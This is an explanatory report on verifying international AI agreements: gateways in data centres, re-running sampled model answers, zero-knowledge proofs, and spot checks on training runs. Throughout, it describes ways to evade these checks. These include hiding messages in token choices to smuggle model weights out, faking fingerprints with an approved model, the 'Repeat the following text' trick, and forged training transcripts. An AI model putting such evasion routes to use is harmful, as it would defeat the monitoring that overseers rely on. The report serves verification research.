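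Many hardware flaws also cannot be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost $120 billion, or $30,000 each. At that price, replacing the 20.2 million frontier chips mentioned earlier would cost about $600 billion. Designing new features into chips and waiting for those chips to replace the old ones would take years. Harack and colleagues think external devices might take as little as several months of focused work, partly because they can use older, simpler chips that both sides could inspect or make together.

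External monitors have serious weaknesses too. Tapping every connection between chips would require changes to proprietary equipment, some of it packaged together with the chips. Even with all that traffic recorded, nobody knows how to prove that a cluster ran only the declared program. Power meters are simpler, and B could use them to compare the electricity a cluster used with what the declared jobs should have needed, but only a large discrepancy would stand out. A small margin of error might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

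A and B could use both the chips' security features and B's taps. A weakness in one would not help A get past the other.

If the agreement only has to prevent training, recording may be unnecessary. Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than answering questions does, so a cap on the speed of the links between groups of chips could block training while still letting the chips answer questions. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports experiments in which such limits separated the two, and mentions a working prototype by Amodo. But a speed limit could not show which model answered a question or what the customer used it for.

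### Storage and leaks

Cankaya and colleagues calculated how much data would need to be stored for a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second continuously. They assumed the most wasteful format, in which every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of overhead. The total comes to 40 gigabytes a second.

| Stored for one year | Volume | Cost of disks |
|---|---|---|
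| A's plaintext | 1,260 petabytes | €22.5 million |
| B's hashes, one per packet | 200 petabytes | €3.6 million |

These costs are based on a price of €500 for a 28-terabyte disk. A's storage would cost less than 1 per cent of the price of such a data centre, but far more than the taps. Both volumes could be much smaller. One hash for every 100 packets would cut B's storage to two petabytes, and A could store only the tokens and rebuild the wrapping when needed. Hashing is also cheap. By the researchers' figures, a reprogrammable chip that costs about $4,000 could hash all 40 gigabytes a second with a fraction of its capacity.

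The gateway cannot stop every hidden message, and the largest remaining channel is the content of the models' answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information if re-runs have to tolerate small differences in output. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips at full capacity and A controlling every answer, that adds up to about 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. The gateway would therefore not reliably keep a secretly trained model inside the building until re-runs can match the original output exactly. Other channels are much smaller. Faked equipment failures, for example, could carry about a thousand bits a day.

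The estimates cover only what leaves the data centre, and the design does not limit hidden messages coming in. Even on the way out, a forbidden job with a very short result, such as a yes or a no, could send that result within almost any limit.

### What exists so far

As of the 2026 paper, the gateway was a design with a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A real device would have to handle about 8,000 times as much traffic for the data centre in the storage example. But many of its parts are already in commercial use. The German stock exchange has 60 devices that copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers have also built equipment that removes hidden messages from packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, using a programmable network switch that one party controlled. Nobody has yet built this equipment in the simpler, fixed circuitry that rival states would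 probably want.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. It could consist of one server to run a model, one gateway and one server to do the checking, since a larger system would mostly need more of the same parts. The evaluation environment, with its three independent computers, has also been designed but not built.

Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 researchers and others mostly agreed on this general approach, with external devices in the data centre and a separate cluster for the checks. It also describes the community working on AI treaty verification in mainland China as "essentially nonexistent". The system is meant to work without trust between the two countries, but it has so far had little scrutiny from China.

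## Can a sampled AI answer be re-run and matched?

Once the draw has picked one of A's answers, B's side can put the same question to the same model and compare the results. This comparison would be conclusive for most software, but an AI model often gives a slightly different result the second time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers.

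### Three numbers, two sums

The cause is rounding. Chips normally store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of digits, and they round after each addition. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

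Real chips keep more digits, but a model adds up thousands of products at each step. To save time, the chip splits a long sum into parts, adds them up in parallel and combines the results. How it splits the sum depends on the type of chip, the software version, how many chips share the model, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. Batch size changes with demand, so even the same machine can split the sums differently for the same question a minute later.

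Tiny rounding differences can lead to larger differences in the answer. A model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible token before choosing one. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

B therefore can't rely on comparing hashes of the two answers. If it accepts near matches instead, A gains some room to cheat. A could run a version of the model that needs less compute, hide messages in its choices between almost equally likely tokens, or blame a real discrepancy on rounding.

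### Scoring near misses

Karvonen and colleagues leave A much less room by making its random choices repeatable. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random. One common method adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can generate them again.

To check an answer, B feeds the question and A's complete answer into its own copy of the model. A single pass gives the scores at every position, and an early mismatch doesn't affect later scores because B always continues from A's text. B then adds the same random numbers that A used and sees which token should have been chosen at each position.

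Suppose B's highest totals at one position are 5.20 for "blue" and 5.18 for "green". If A's answer has "blue" there, the position scores zero. "Green" would score 0.02, a gap that rounding could explain. "Seven", with a total of 1.70, would score 3.50, which is too large for rounding to explain. B caps extreme scores, averages over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs. This method is called Token-DiFR, short for "divergence from reference".

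They tested it on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated about a million tokens with each model in each of nine set-ups. Some set-ups were honest but used different chips or software, and others contained a deliberate change. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in the honest set-ups.

| Change | Tokens needed to detect it reliably |
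|---|---|
| Weights stored with 4 bits each instead of 16 | About 300 |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 |
| Working memory stored with 8 bits per number | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Slightly more random choices (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | A few thousand, on matching hardware |

The researchers measured accuracy at false alarm rates of up to 1 per cent. That is too high for B to treat each alarm as an accusation, since 3,000 checks a day could produce 30 false alarms. B could set a stricter threshold, but it would need more tokens. An average answer has about 600, so B would have to pool several answers to find the subtler changes. Pooling works if A made the change in every answer, but B would miss a single bad answer because the others would average it out.

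Different hardware makes the task harder. When the researchers pooled honest runs of the largest model from two types of chip, the usual average no longer detected the small temperature change. One honest program, from Hugging Face, differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit memory did, and the researchers left it out of the main comparison. Rivals would have to agree in advance on which programs count as honest.

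B needs the seed to re-run a sampled answer and match it. Without the seed, B can still measure how improbable A's answers are under the model on average, but Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting the temperature until the average matched the expected value. A must not choose the seed alone, or it could try many seeds until one produced an answer that carried a hidden message. The two sides could generate seeds by coin flip.

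Similar scoring also limits how much data A can smuggle out in its answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit for Qwen3-30B-A3B at less than 0.5 per cent of the information that could otherwise leave. Stealing a model's weights this way would then take more than 200 days instead of one. In a very large data centre, though, even a small fraction amounts to a lot of data, as the estimate of 40 megabits a second in the previous section suggests.

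### Fingerprints of the calculation

Comparing tokens gives B limited evidence, because a slightly altered model picks the same token more than 95 per cent of the time. Activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model, show a change much sooner. TOPLOC, a 2025 method, has the provider record the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. Each record takes 258 bytes, according to *VeriLLM*. The verifier runs the text through the model again and compares the activations with the record.

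Karvonen and colleagues' own version, Activation-DiFR, condenses the activations into a few numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides know. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

Fingerprints do not need a shared seed, but they show only that the approved model produces these activations when it reads the text, not that it wrote the text. A could have a forbidden model write the answer, then run the approved model over it and record genuine fingerprints. This gap matters more for a treaty than for a customer, because a company trying to save money would gain nothing if it still had to run the approved model, while a state hiding a forbidden model would accept the extra computation. Token-DiFR should detect this, because the forbidden model's tokens would not match the ones that the approved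 model produces with the seed.

*VeriLLM* combines fingerprints with the audit steps described earlier. Each computer commits to its activations in a Merkle tree, and other computers re-run the answer and compare randomly chosen values, with tolerances based on tests of real hardware. *VeriLLM* estimates that checking takes about 1 per cent of the computation needed to produce the answer. That looks optimistic, since Karvonen and colleagues cite only a three- to fivefold speed-up from processing a finished text in one pass. The design also relies on most checkers in the network being honest, so it would not help two rivals who trust only themselves.

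### Reproducing every rounding

B would not need a tolerance if it could repeat A's rounding exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that this is usually possible. Repeated runs of unmodified software with the same settings gave bit-identical results, even on different physical chips of the same type. The exceptions came from a few routines in which parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. For one model, switching to another routine solved the problem.

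A would have to record five things:

1. the type of chip
2. the exact weights, in the form in which the chips used them
3. how A split the model across chips
4. the software versions, including any custom routines
5. the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while the system is running, and recording it usually takes one whole number per step. A would also keep a hash of some activations from late in the calculation, because the tokens alone would not reveal most rounding differences. The hash changes if even one bit of those activations changes.

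Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so B needs no AI chips. It reproduces Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion weights, as it runs on four types of Nvidia chip. Most tests covered single blocks of the model, and in one test all 71 million intermediate values matched. Cankaya also matched a full pass through the model on one type of chip. The main failure was on H100 chips with short texts, where Nvidia's software sometimes switched to a proprietary routine that the program does not imitate.

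Cankaya gives no running time for the program but estimates that imitating the rounding takes at least ten times as much work as the calculation itself. By that estimate, checking 3,200 average requests a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would keep about 30 large server processors busy. Each request would take at least 12 minutes on one processor, which is slow for a customer but fast enough for an audit that samples a few thousand records.

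The program covers only Nvidia chips and does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the weights. Most leading models use this design. Cankaya expects that supporting them will require no new arithmetic, because the code of one such model uses only operations the program already imitates. Repeated runs of several such models also matched exactly.

The alternative is to re-run the job on the same type of chip at normal speed. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that gave identical results on two separate H100 machines, even when the batch size varied by 20 per cent. Its answers took 1.8 per cent longer. Results from A100 and H100 chips did not match, so the verifier would need every type of chip that A uses.

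Software that gives the same result at any batch size makes re-running simpler, but it also removes some evidence of how many requests were processed together. Suppose A processes 33 requests together but reports 32 to hide a forbidden one. If the rounding depends on batch size, B's re-run with 32 may not match. B still can't count on catching A, because in Cankaya's tests neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and batch size stopped affecting the results of processing a prompt once the prompt passed about 4,000 tokens.

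### Does all the software have to stand still?

A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that an exact re-run requires every layer of software to behave predictably, from the mathematical libraries to the compiler and every custom routine. A single unpredictable component would prevent a match, and any update could. The commenter predicted that this burden would drive serious work, honest or not, onto hardware outside the monitoring system.

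The draft's author replied that the main inference programs already give repeatable results under fixed conditions. With V4, a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, results do not depend on batch size either. Developers want repeatable calculations anyway, because they make training more stable. The commenter agreed about inference but not about training, which uses more of the unpredictable routines.

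For inference, then, the burden is mostly record-keeping. Cankaya found that one software update changed nothing, while an earlier one shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent. If B can challenge a two-year-old record, someone has to keep the software from that time working. A must also let its custom routines into the sealed facility, which it may resist because they are trade secrets.

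### Proofs instead of re-runs

Zero-knowledge proofs, the fallback mentioned earlier, would make re-runs unnecessary. Checking a proof can take much less work than repeating the calculation, because random tests can expose errors with little computation. Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose A claims that multiplying tables W and X gives table Y. B picks a random column of numbers, r, and checks whether W × (X × r) equals Y × r. Each product multiplies a table by a single column, so the test takes far less work than computing W × X. If any entry in Y is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ.

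As before, A must commit to Y before r is drawn and open it afterwards. If A knew r first, it could arrange its errors to cancel out. Proof systems for AI extend such tests to the whole model and use commitments so that B does not need to hold the tables. For steps other than multiplication and addition, A proves that each pair of input and output is in an agreed table of correct pairs.

zkLLM (2024) was the first system fast enough for models with billions of weights, taking 803 seconds per proof for a model with 13 billion. A single proof can cover a whole answer, because once the answer exists, the model can process all of it in a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for each token.

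Proofs have since become much cheaper. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one chip. A proof of this length costs 6.4 cents, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. The system takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as to compute them. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which handles a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, about 16 billion of them active for each token. It proves about 111 tokens a second on one H100.

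The table shows what ten chips could certify in a day if every proof covered a randomly chosen text and none failed.

| System | Length of each text | Proofs a day | Violating share ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2,048 tokens | 1,080 | Above 0.28% |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens | 9,300 | Above 0.03% |
| FlashProve | 1,024 tokens | 94,000 | Above 0.003% |

The three systems ran on different chips, so not all of the improvement comes from better methods. The FlashProve figure is also too favourable, because by default each proof checks only the last token of the text, which a forbidden model would sometimes also produce. Still, price is no longer the main obstacle, since the 3,000 proofs needed to rule out violations above 0.1 per cent would cost $192 at 6.4 cents each.

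A bigger difficulty is that the proofs cover a different version of the model. They work with whole numbers, so Solberg had to convert Qwen2.5-32B to integer arithmetic. The converted model's top-ranked token matches the original's at only 86.3 per cent of positions. On two newer models, the conversion lowered scores on standard tests by less than two percentage points, so customers might not notice the difference. But a proof about the integer version does not verify an answer that A produced with the ordinary one, so A would have to serve the integer version to its customers.

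Using integer arithmetic would have a second benefit. Integer addition is exact, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result, and Baker and colleagues call integer arithmetic the simplest solution to the rounding problem. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results from a language model on two different families of processor. B could then re-run answers exactly on hardware of its choice. In principle, a proof could instead cover Cankaya's imitation of floating-point rounding, but nobody has done this yet.

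The proof systems also differ in how well they keep a model's weights secret. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Ten chips would produce that many in just over two days. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment to them works for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit by adding fresh random masking to every proof.

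The proof systems also differ in their cryptography. zkLLM relies on pairings, which a large quantum computer could break, so a state with one might be able to forge zkLLM proofs. Sable and FlashProve rely on hashes instead.

A can also save work by proving only part of each calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* divided a pass through Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces and proved five of them, two fixed and three chosen at random from the other 161, in 21 minutes on ordinary processors. If exactly one of those 161 pieces was false, the proof had a 1.9 per cent chance of covering it. B would need 160 independent checks to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the same false piece, so a partial proof gives little assurance about any single answer.

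### Model, settings and input

The claim B can check best today is which model produced an answer. A few hundred tokens are enough to distinguish a model from a compressed copy, and fewer should be enough to detect a different model. The check requires the model's weights, so a secret model has to be checked in the sealed facility, with a commitment to show that A supplied the approved version. Anyone can already test companies that serve open models by requesting answers with the randomness turned off, although a dishonest company could use the advertised model only for those requests.

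Settings are harder to check, and B's success depends on how closely it can reproduce A's hardware. When Cankaya re-ran A100 calculations on an H100 without imitating the A100's rounding, a change in the compression format produced a difference more than 20 times the normal one between the chips, but a change in batch size did not stand out. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject.

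B can confirm that a given input leads to the recorded output, but it also has to know where the input came from. Suppose a forbidden model inside A's data centre writes a report. A could then tell an approved model, "Repeat the following text", and paste in the report. Re-running the approved model would reproduce the answer, and a zero-knowledge proof of the run would also pass. B therefore has to require every part of the prompt, including A's standing instructions to the model, to appear either in the hashed traffic that entered the data centre or in an earlier answer that B can also check.

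## Can a training run be checked by re-running parts of it?

B can re-run one of A's answers in seconds or minutes, but re-running a whole training run would take as much computing as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that routinely re-ran whole training runs would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. B can instead re-run a few short stretches chosen at random, if A has saved the data needed to restart the run partway through.

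### The training transcript

A training transcript is the record that makes a restart possible. Suppose A trains a permitted model in 50,000 steps. The transcript would hold:

- the training data, in the order in which the run used them
- the code and its settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights
- the random seeds, which determine the starting weights and any later random choices
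- checkpoints, which are copies of the model that A saves at intervals, here every 500 steps

For most training programs, a checkpoint has to include the optimizer state as well as the weights. The optimizer state is a set of running averages of recent adjustments, which the program uses to work out the next adjustment. With Adam, a common method, it takes up twice as much space as the weights, as Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues note in *Verde* (2025).

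Developers already save checkpoints during large runs. For a check, A must also commit to the data, code and seeds before the run, and to each new checkpoint after every 500 steps by sending B a salted hash of it. By the end, B has 101 hashes, marking the start and end of each of the 100 stretches, and knows when each hash arrived.

### From checkpoint 41 to checkpoint 42

After the last commitment, a random draw picks the stretch between checkpoints 41 and 42. The check could take place in the sealed facility described earlier:

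1. A supplies both checkpoints, the code, and the data for steps 20,501 to 21,000.
2. The facility's computers compare all of this with A's commitments.
3. They load checkpoint 41 and run the 500 steps.
4. They measure how far their result is from checkpoint 42, and divide this by the distance the weights moved during the re-run.

Suppose the re-run moves the weights a distance of 10 and ends 0.2 away from checkpoint 42. The error is 0.2/10, or 0.02, which passes if the tolerance is 0.05. If A had skipped the stretch and saved checkpoint 41 again under the number 42, the error would be 1. The check needs a tolerance because rounding differences build up over 500 steps. Nguyen and colleagues use this measure and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in re-runs of the verifier's own training.

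If the stretches to check were drawn during the run, A could save space by deleting checkpoints as it went. But if B always checked exactly ten stretches, A would know after the tenth that it could safely fake the rest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding separately whether to check each stretch, with the same small probability each time, so that A never knows whether another check is coming.

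The stretches must also connect. Otherwise A could commit to pieces of a permitted run and present a different model as the result. *OVIG* prevents this with a single sequence of checkpoints, in which each stretch starts where the previous one ended. The first checkpoint must match the declared starting model, and the last must match the finished model.

### Proof-of-learning and its failures

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof-of-learning, in which a verifier re-runs parts of a training run. They wanted to settle disputes over who owned a model, since a thief who copied the finished weights would have no record of how they were trained. The verifier re-ran the parts of the run in which the weights had changed most.

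By 2022, other researchers had shown that forged records could pass, and could take less work to make than real training. A forger could choose convenient starting weights, adjust the data, or hide false checkpoints within the tolerance for rounding. The forger could also predict which stretches would be re-run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests using proof-of-learning to show that a developer trained only on a public collection of data. It warns that the starting weights must not come from earlier training on private data.

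Proof-of-learning also had to stop only forgers who used less computing than the original training run, because a thief has no reason to use more. A treaty would have to deal with states that might be willing to use more to hide a forbidden model.

Shavit adapted the idea to agreements on AI in 2023. The prover must produce a transcript that accounts for every hash of weights that inspectors find on its chips. A could not leave out a run it wanted to hide, because the hashes would show that other weights had been on the chips. Shavit did not work out how to tell a real transcript from a fake one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud took up that problem a few months later.

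### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues call their approach proof-of-training-data. A calculates its random seed by hashing the whole dataset together with a short number it chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character of the data would change both unpredictably, so A cannot tailor its data to the weights the model will have during training.

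They also found a test that B can apply to every stretch. Just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. B can therefore try checkpoint 42 on 1 per cent of the texts that A says it used since checkpoint 41. If A trained on something else, the advantage will be missing. Testing the whole run this way takes about 1.3 per cent of the computing used for the run itself.

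In the main experiments, the researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They then simulated several kinds of forgery.

| Forgery | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| Switching to a different run partway through | A jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier data |
| Hiding the jump with invented checkpoints in between | No memory of the declared data |
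| Adding undeclared data to one stretch | An unusually large change in the weights, which a re-run confirmed |
| Leaving out 5 per cent or more of the declared data | Weaker memory of the declared data |

Switching runs is the most serious of these for a limit on training size, because one false stretch could hide an entire secret run. Random re-runs would probably miss a single false stretch, but the jump in the weights would stand out. If A spread the jump over many stretches to hide it, random re-runs would probably check at least one of them. B therefore needs both the low-compute test on every stretch and the random re-runs.

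The memory test cannot detect added data, since B does not know which texts to try. This is a serious gap for a treaty because a state is more likely to hide extra training than to exaggerate how much it did. Re-running would expose additions spread across the run, but Choi and colleagues accept that it would miss a modest amount of data added in a few stretches. They do not claim that their tests are provably secure. *OVIG* later reported that an attack designed to stay within the verifier's limits got past both proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in some settings.

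### Finding the step in dispute

If the re-run from checkpoint 41 does not match, A may blame B's equipment. A third state may not have enough chips to repeat all 500 steps, but it can settle the argument by repeating only the first step on which A and B disagree.

Both sides hash their weights after every step. The hashes match at step 20,500 but differ at step 21,000, so the referee compares the hashes halfway between and repeats this in whichever half contains the first difference. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses this method, which would take nine comparisons for 500 steps. In Verde, built by Arun and colleagues, the referee compares up to 100 hashes at once and would need two rounds.

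Verde then searches inside the disputed step, which consists of many operations such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Both sides hash each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the inputs match but the outputs differ, and repeats only that one. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model, so a third state could check B's accusation with modest equipment.

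Both systems were designed for customers who pay someone else to train a model. A second party repeats the entire run, and the customer gets the right result if at least one of the two parties is honest. That at least doubles the cost of training, which would be far too much for a frontier run. Rivals could still use the same search when a sampled stretch fails its check.

The search works only if honest parties get identical results down to the last bit, because otherwise it would stop at the first harmless rounding difference. Verde does this by fixing the order of every addition. Srivastava and colleagues instead train with more digits than necessary and then round. The trainer records which way it rounded wherever another chip might have rounded differently, and the auditor copies those choices. This gave identical results on three types of Nvidia chip. For GPT-2, the log took up about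 20 megabytes a step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded choices. A dishonest trainer could misreport some of the choices, but that would only let it choose among models that differed by a few roundings.

### Auditing fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues' cloud auditing system divides training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers over a few steps. The provider records the numbers that pass between blocks, so a checker can re-run one block without loading the whole model. They tested the system on models with up to 14 billion weights, and a block of four layers and 16 steps took about two minutes to check.

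The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. Jin and colleagues calculated these figures for a model with 8 billion weights:

| Cheating | Share of all blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half the steps | 5% | 99% |
| Replacing 10% of the training data | 20% | 36% |
| Replacing 10% of the training data, when only blocks that read data are checked | 10% | 98% |
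| Altering 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50% |

The last row shows a weakness of spot checks on training. Each step starts from the weights that the previous one left, so a single false step can change the finished model even if every later step re-runs perfectly. This weakness matters less for enforcing a limit on the size of training runs than for a customer worried about sabotage, provided that B also looks for jumps in the weights.

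The checks rely on confidential computing, which has the weaknesses described earlier, so B would probably want them run in the sealed facility instead. The records are also large, at 179 gigabytes or more for 2,048 training examples with the largest model.

*OVIG* compares gradients instead of weights. A gradient is the set of adjustments to the weights calculated from a batch of data. Training programs often limit or scale down these adjustments before applying them, which can make tampering harder to see in the weights. The checker calculates the gradient twice for the same data, once from the re-run's weights and once from the claimed weights. The researchers set the tolerance for differences by comparing honest re-runs on ten types of chip. All the forgeries they tried failed the check, including some by an attacker who knew the rule. At worst, 1.1 per cent of honest stretches also failed,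 when the researchers applied a tolerance from one dataset to another. At that rate, 300 checks would produce about three false alarms.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

*zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof for training neural networks. Liu and Sharma (2026) report in *Training Witnesses* that it takes less than a second per step for a network with 10 million weights. A 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues combines the proofs for successive steps into one small proof but is much slower. Srivastava and colleagues report that it took 22 minutes for one step of training a 10-million-weight image network on 16 images, while Arun and colleagues report about 15 minutes for a training step.

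Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run took 18,000 steps. At 22 minutes a step, proving a run of that length would take 275 days, but proving 300 randomly chosen steps would take less than five days. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems that save work this way.

Researchers have made more progress with adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers can train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapters the natural starting point, since a proof has fewer changes to cover. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that hides the training examples, gradients and optimizer state. It reveals hashes of the starting and finished models, and whether the run followed the agreed policy.

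However, proofs of training generally do not hide the training method, because B needs to know which computation the proof covers. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability* notes that the method is often a trade secret. It may be as valuable to a leading AI developer as the weights, so A might prefer a re-run in a sealed room.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also describes a proof that a finished model reaches a claimed score on test inputs chosen by an auditor. The work this proof takes does not depend on the length of the training run, but it shows only how well the model performs, not how much computing went into it. Liu and Sharma cite a June 2026 paper in which Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue that zero-knowledge verification is possible even for frontier training, though the two systems with the timings above are far smaller in scale.

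### Thousands of chips

Suppose A's 50,000 steps take 10^26 operations in all. At full speed, one H100 chip would need 23 days to repeat a single step and about 32 years to repeat a stretch of 500. B should therefore check many single steps instead of a few long stretches. If 300 random steps all passed, the rule of three would let B conclude with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1 per cent of all the steps were false. Repeating those 300 steps would take 1,000 chips about a week, while repeating one stretch of 500 would take them almost 12 days.

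Checking single steps requires a checkpoint at every step. With a trillion weights and three four-byte numbers per weight, each checkpoint takes up 12 terabytes, so 50,000 of them would take up 600 petabytes. But if a random draw right after each commitment decided whether to keep that step, A would need to store only about 300 pairs of checkpoints, or 7 petabytes. At the disk price used earlier, that would cost about €130,000.

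A facility with 1,000 chips would still be much larger than the three racks that might be enough for checking answers, and both rivals would have to trust it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover could re-run a chosen stretch on its own chips and commit to more closely spaced checkpoints, until the stretch left to check is small enough for the verifier to re-run. Splitting each step into blocks of layers would also help.

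Repeating training exactly is harder when thousands of chips share the work, because they combine their gradients at every step. Verde's exact arithmetic works only on a single chip so far. Arun and colleagues expect fixing the order of the additions to work across many chips too, but have not built this. Srivastava and colleagues also leave training on several chips to future work.

Liu and Sharma have checked pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a language model learns from scratch, on two chips. Their system makes a short fingerprint of the weights at every step and repeats about 1 per cent of the steps on the trainer's own chips. In tests, it caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap enough data to affect the model's behaviour. But it relies on the trainer being unable to alter a disguised program on its own computer. A state that owned the computers might well find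 a way to alter it, so B would want to repeat the sampled steps elsewhere.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The model therefore produces its own training data during training. Choi and colleagues' method does not cover this, because A cannot fix the order of data that do not exist yet. B would have to re-run the model's attempts, using the methods for checking answers described in the previous section, and then re-run the scoring and the changes to the weights. The scoring may involve other models or outside software, which A would also have to record. None of the experiments in this section included reinforcement learning.

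### Runs that the transcript leaves out

A transcript can be accurate and still leave out another run on the same chips. Nguyen and colleagues' system lets scientists experiment freely and record only the runs they want verified. That suits scientific publishing, but verifying a treaty would require counting the experiments too.

B can look for missing runs by accounting for the chips' time. The hashes show when A reached each checkpoint, and a re-run shows how long the work should take. If A took an hour for a stretch that needs 40 minutes on the same number of chips, A would have to explain the other 20 minutes. Chips sometimes fail or sit idle, so B would have to allow some unexplained time, which A could try to use for a small hidden run. The hashes that chips save in Shavit's proposal would help expose such a run. These checks would not reveal a run on hidden hardware.

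### How far from frontier scale?

| Work | Largest model tested | Kind of training | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights | Fine-tuning | 20–40% more time for the trainer |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Pretraining | Up to 19% more time |
| *OVIG* | 4 billion | Fine-tuning | 14% more computing, including re-runs |
| Arun and colleagues | 8 billion | Fine-tuning an adapter | 126% more time |
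| Jin and colleagues | 14 billion | Fine-tuning | 11–28% more time |

These tests are further from frontier training than their model sizes suggest. Jin and colleagues' test with 14 billion weights lasted only about two minutes, and Liu and Sharma measured their method's overhead over 100 million tokens. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run was longer, but it took only about 6.5 × 10^18 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The lowest limit in the proposed agreements mentioned earlier, 10^24 operations, is about 150,000 times higher.

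The share of a run that B must repeat does not grow with the run, so checking should remain manageable at frontier scale. Nobody has yet shown that a second party can restart a run spread over thousands of chips and reproduce a single step closely enough to catch a careful forger.

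## What do random checks miss, and what follows a failed one?

B could re-run every sampled step perfectly and still miss a training run on chips that A never declared, because the sample comes only from A's list.

Baker and colleagues divide B's task into checking that A's declared jobs are what A claims and follow the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that A has no hidden data centres. A needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the easiest, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose B has a 95 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run on declared chips but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. A would then build a hidden data centre, and B would gain nothing by opening more records. To deter A, the loss if caught would have to be four times the gain if not caught.

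### How much computing could stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten put a rough upper limit of about a million chips on the largest hidden cluster. They start from figures by the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has located the sites of only 15 per cent, partly because it looked only for large data centres that it could confirm from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips with no identified owner, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

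The table shows how long a hidden cluster of H100 chips would take to complete a forbidden run at full speed. Real runs would take two or three times as long.

| Hidden chips | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months |
| 1,000,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 12 days |

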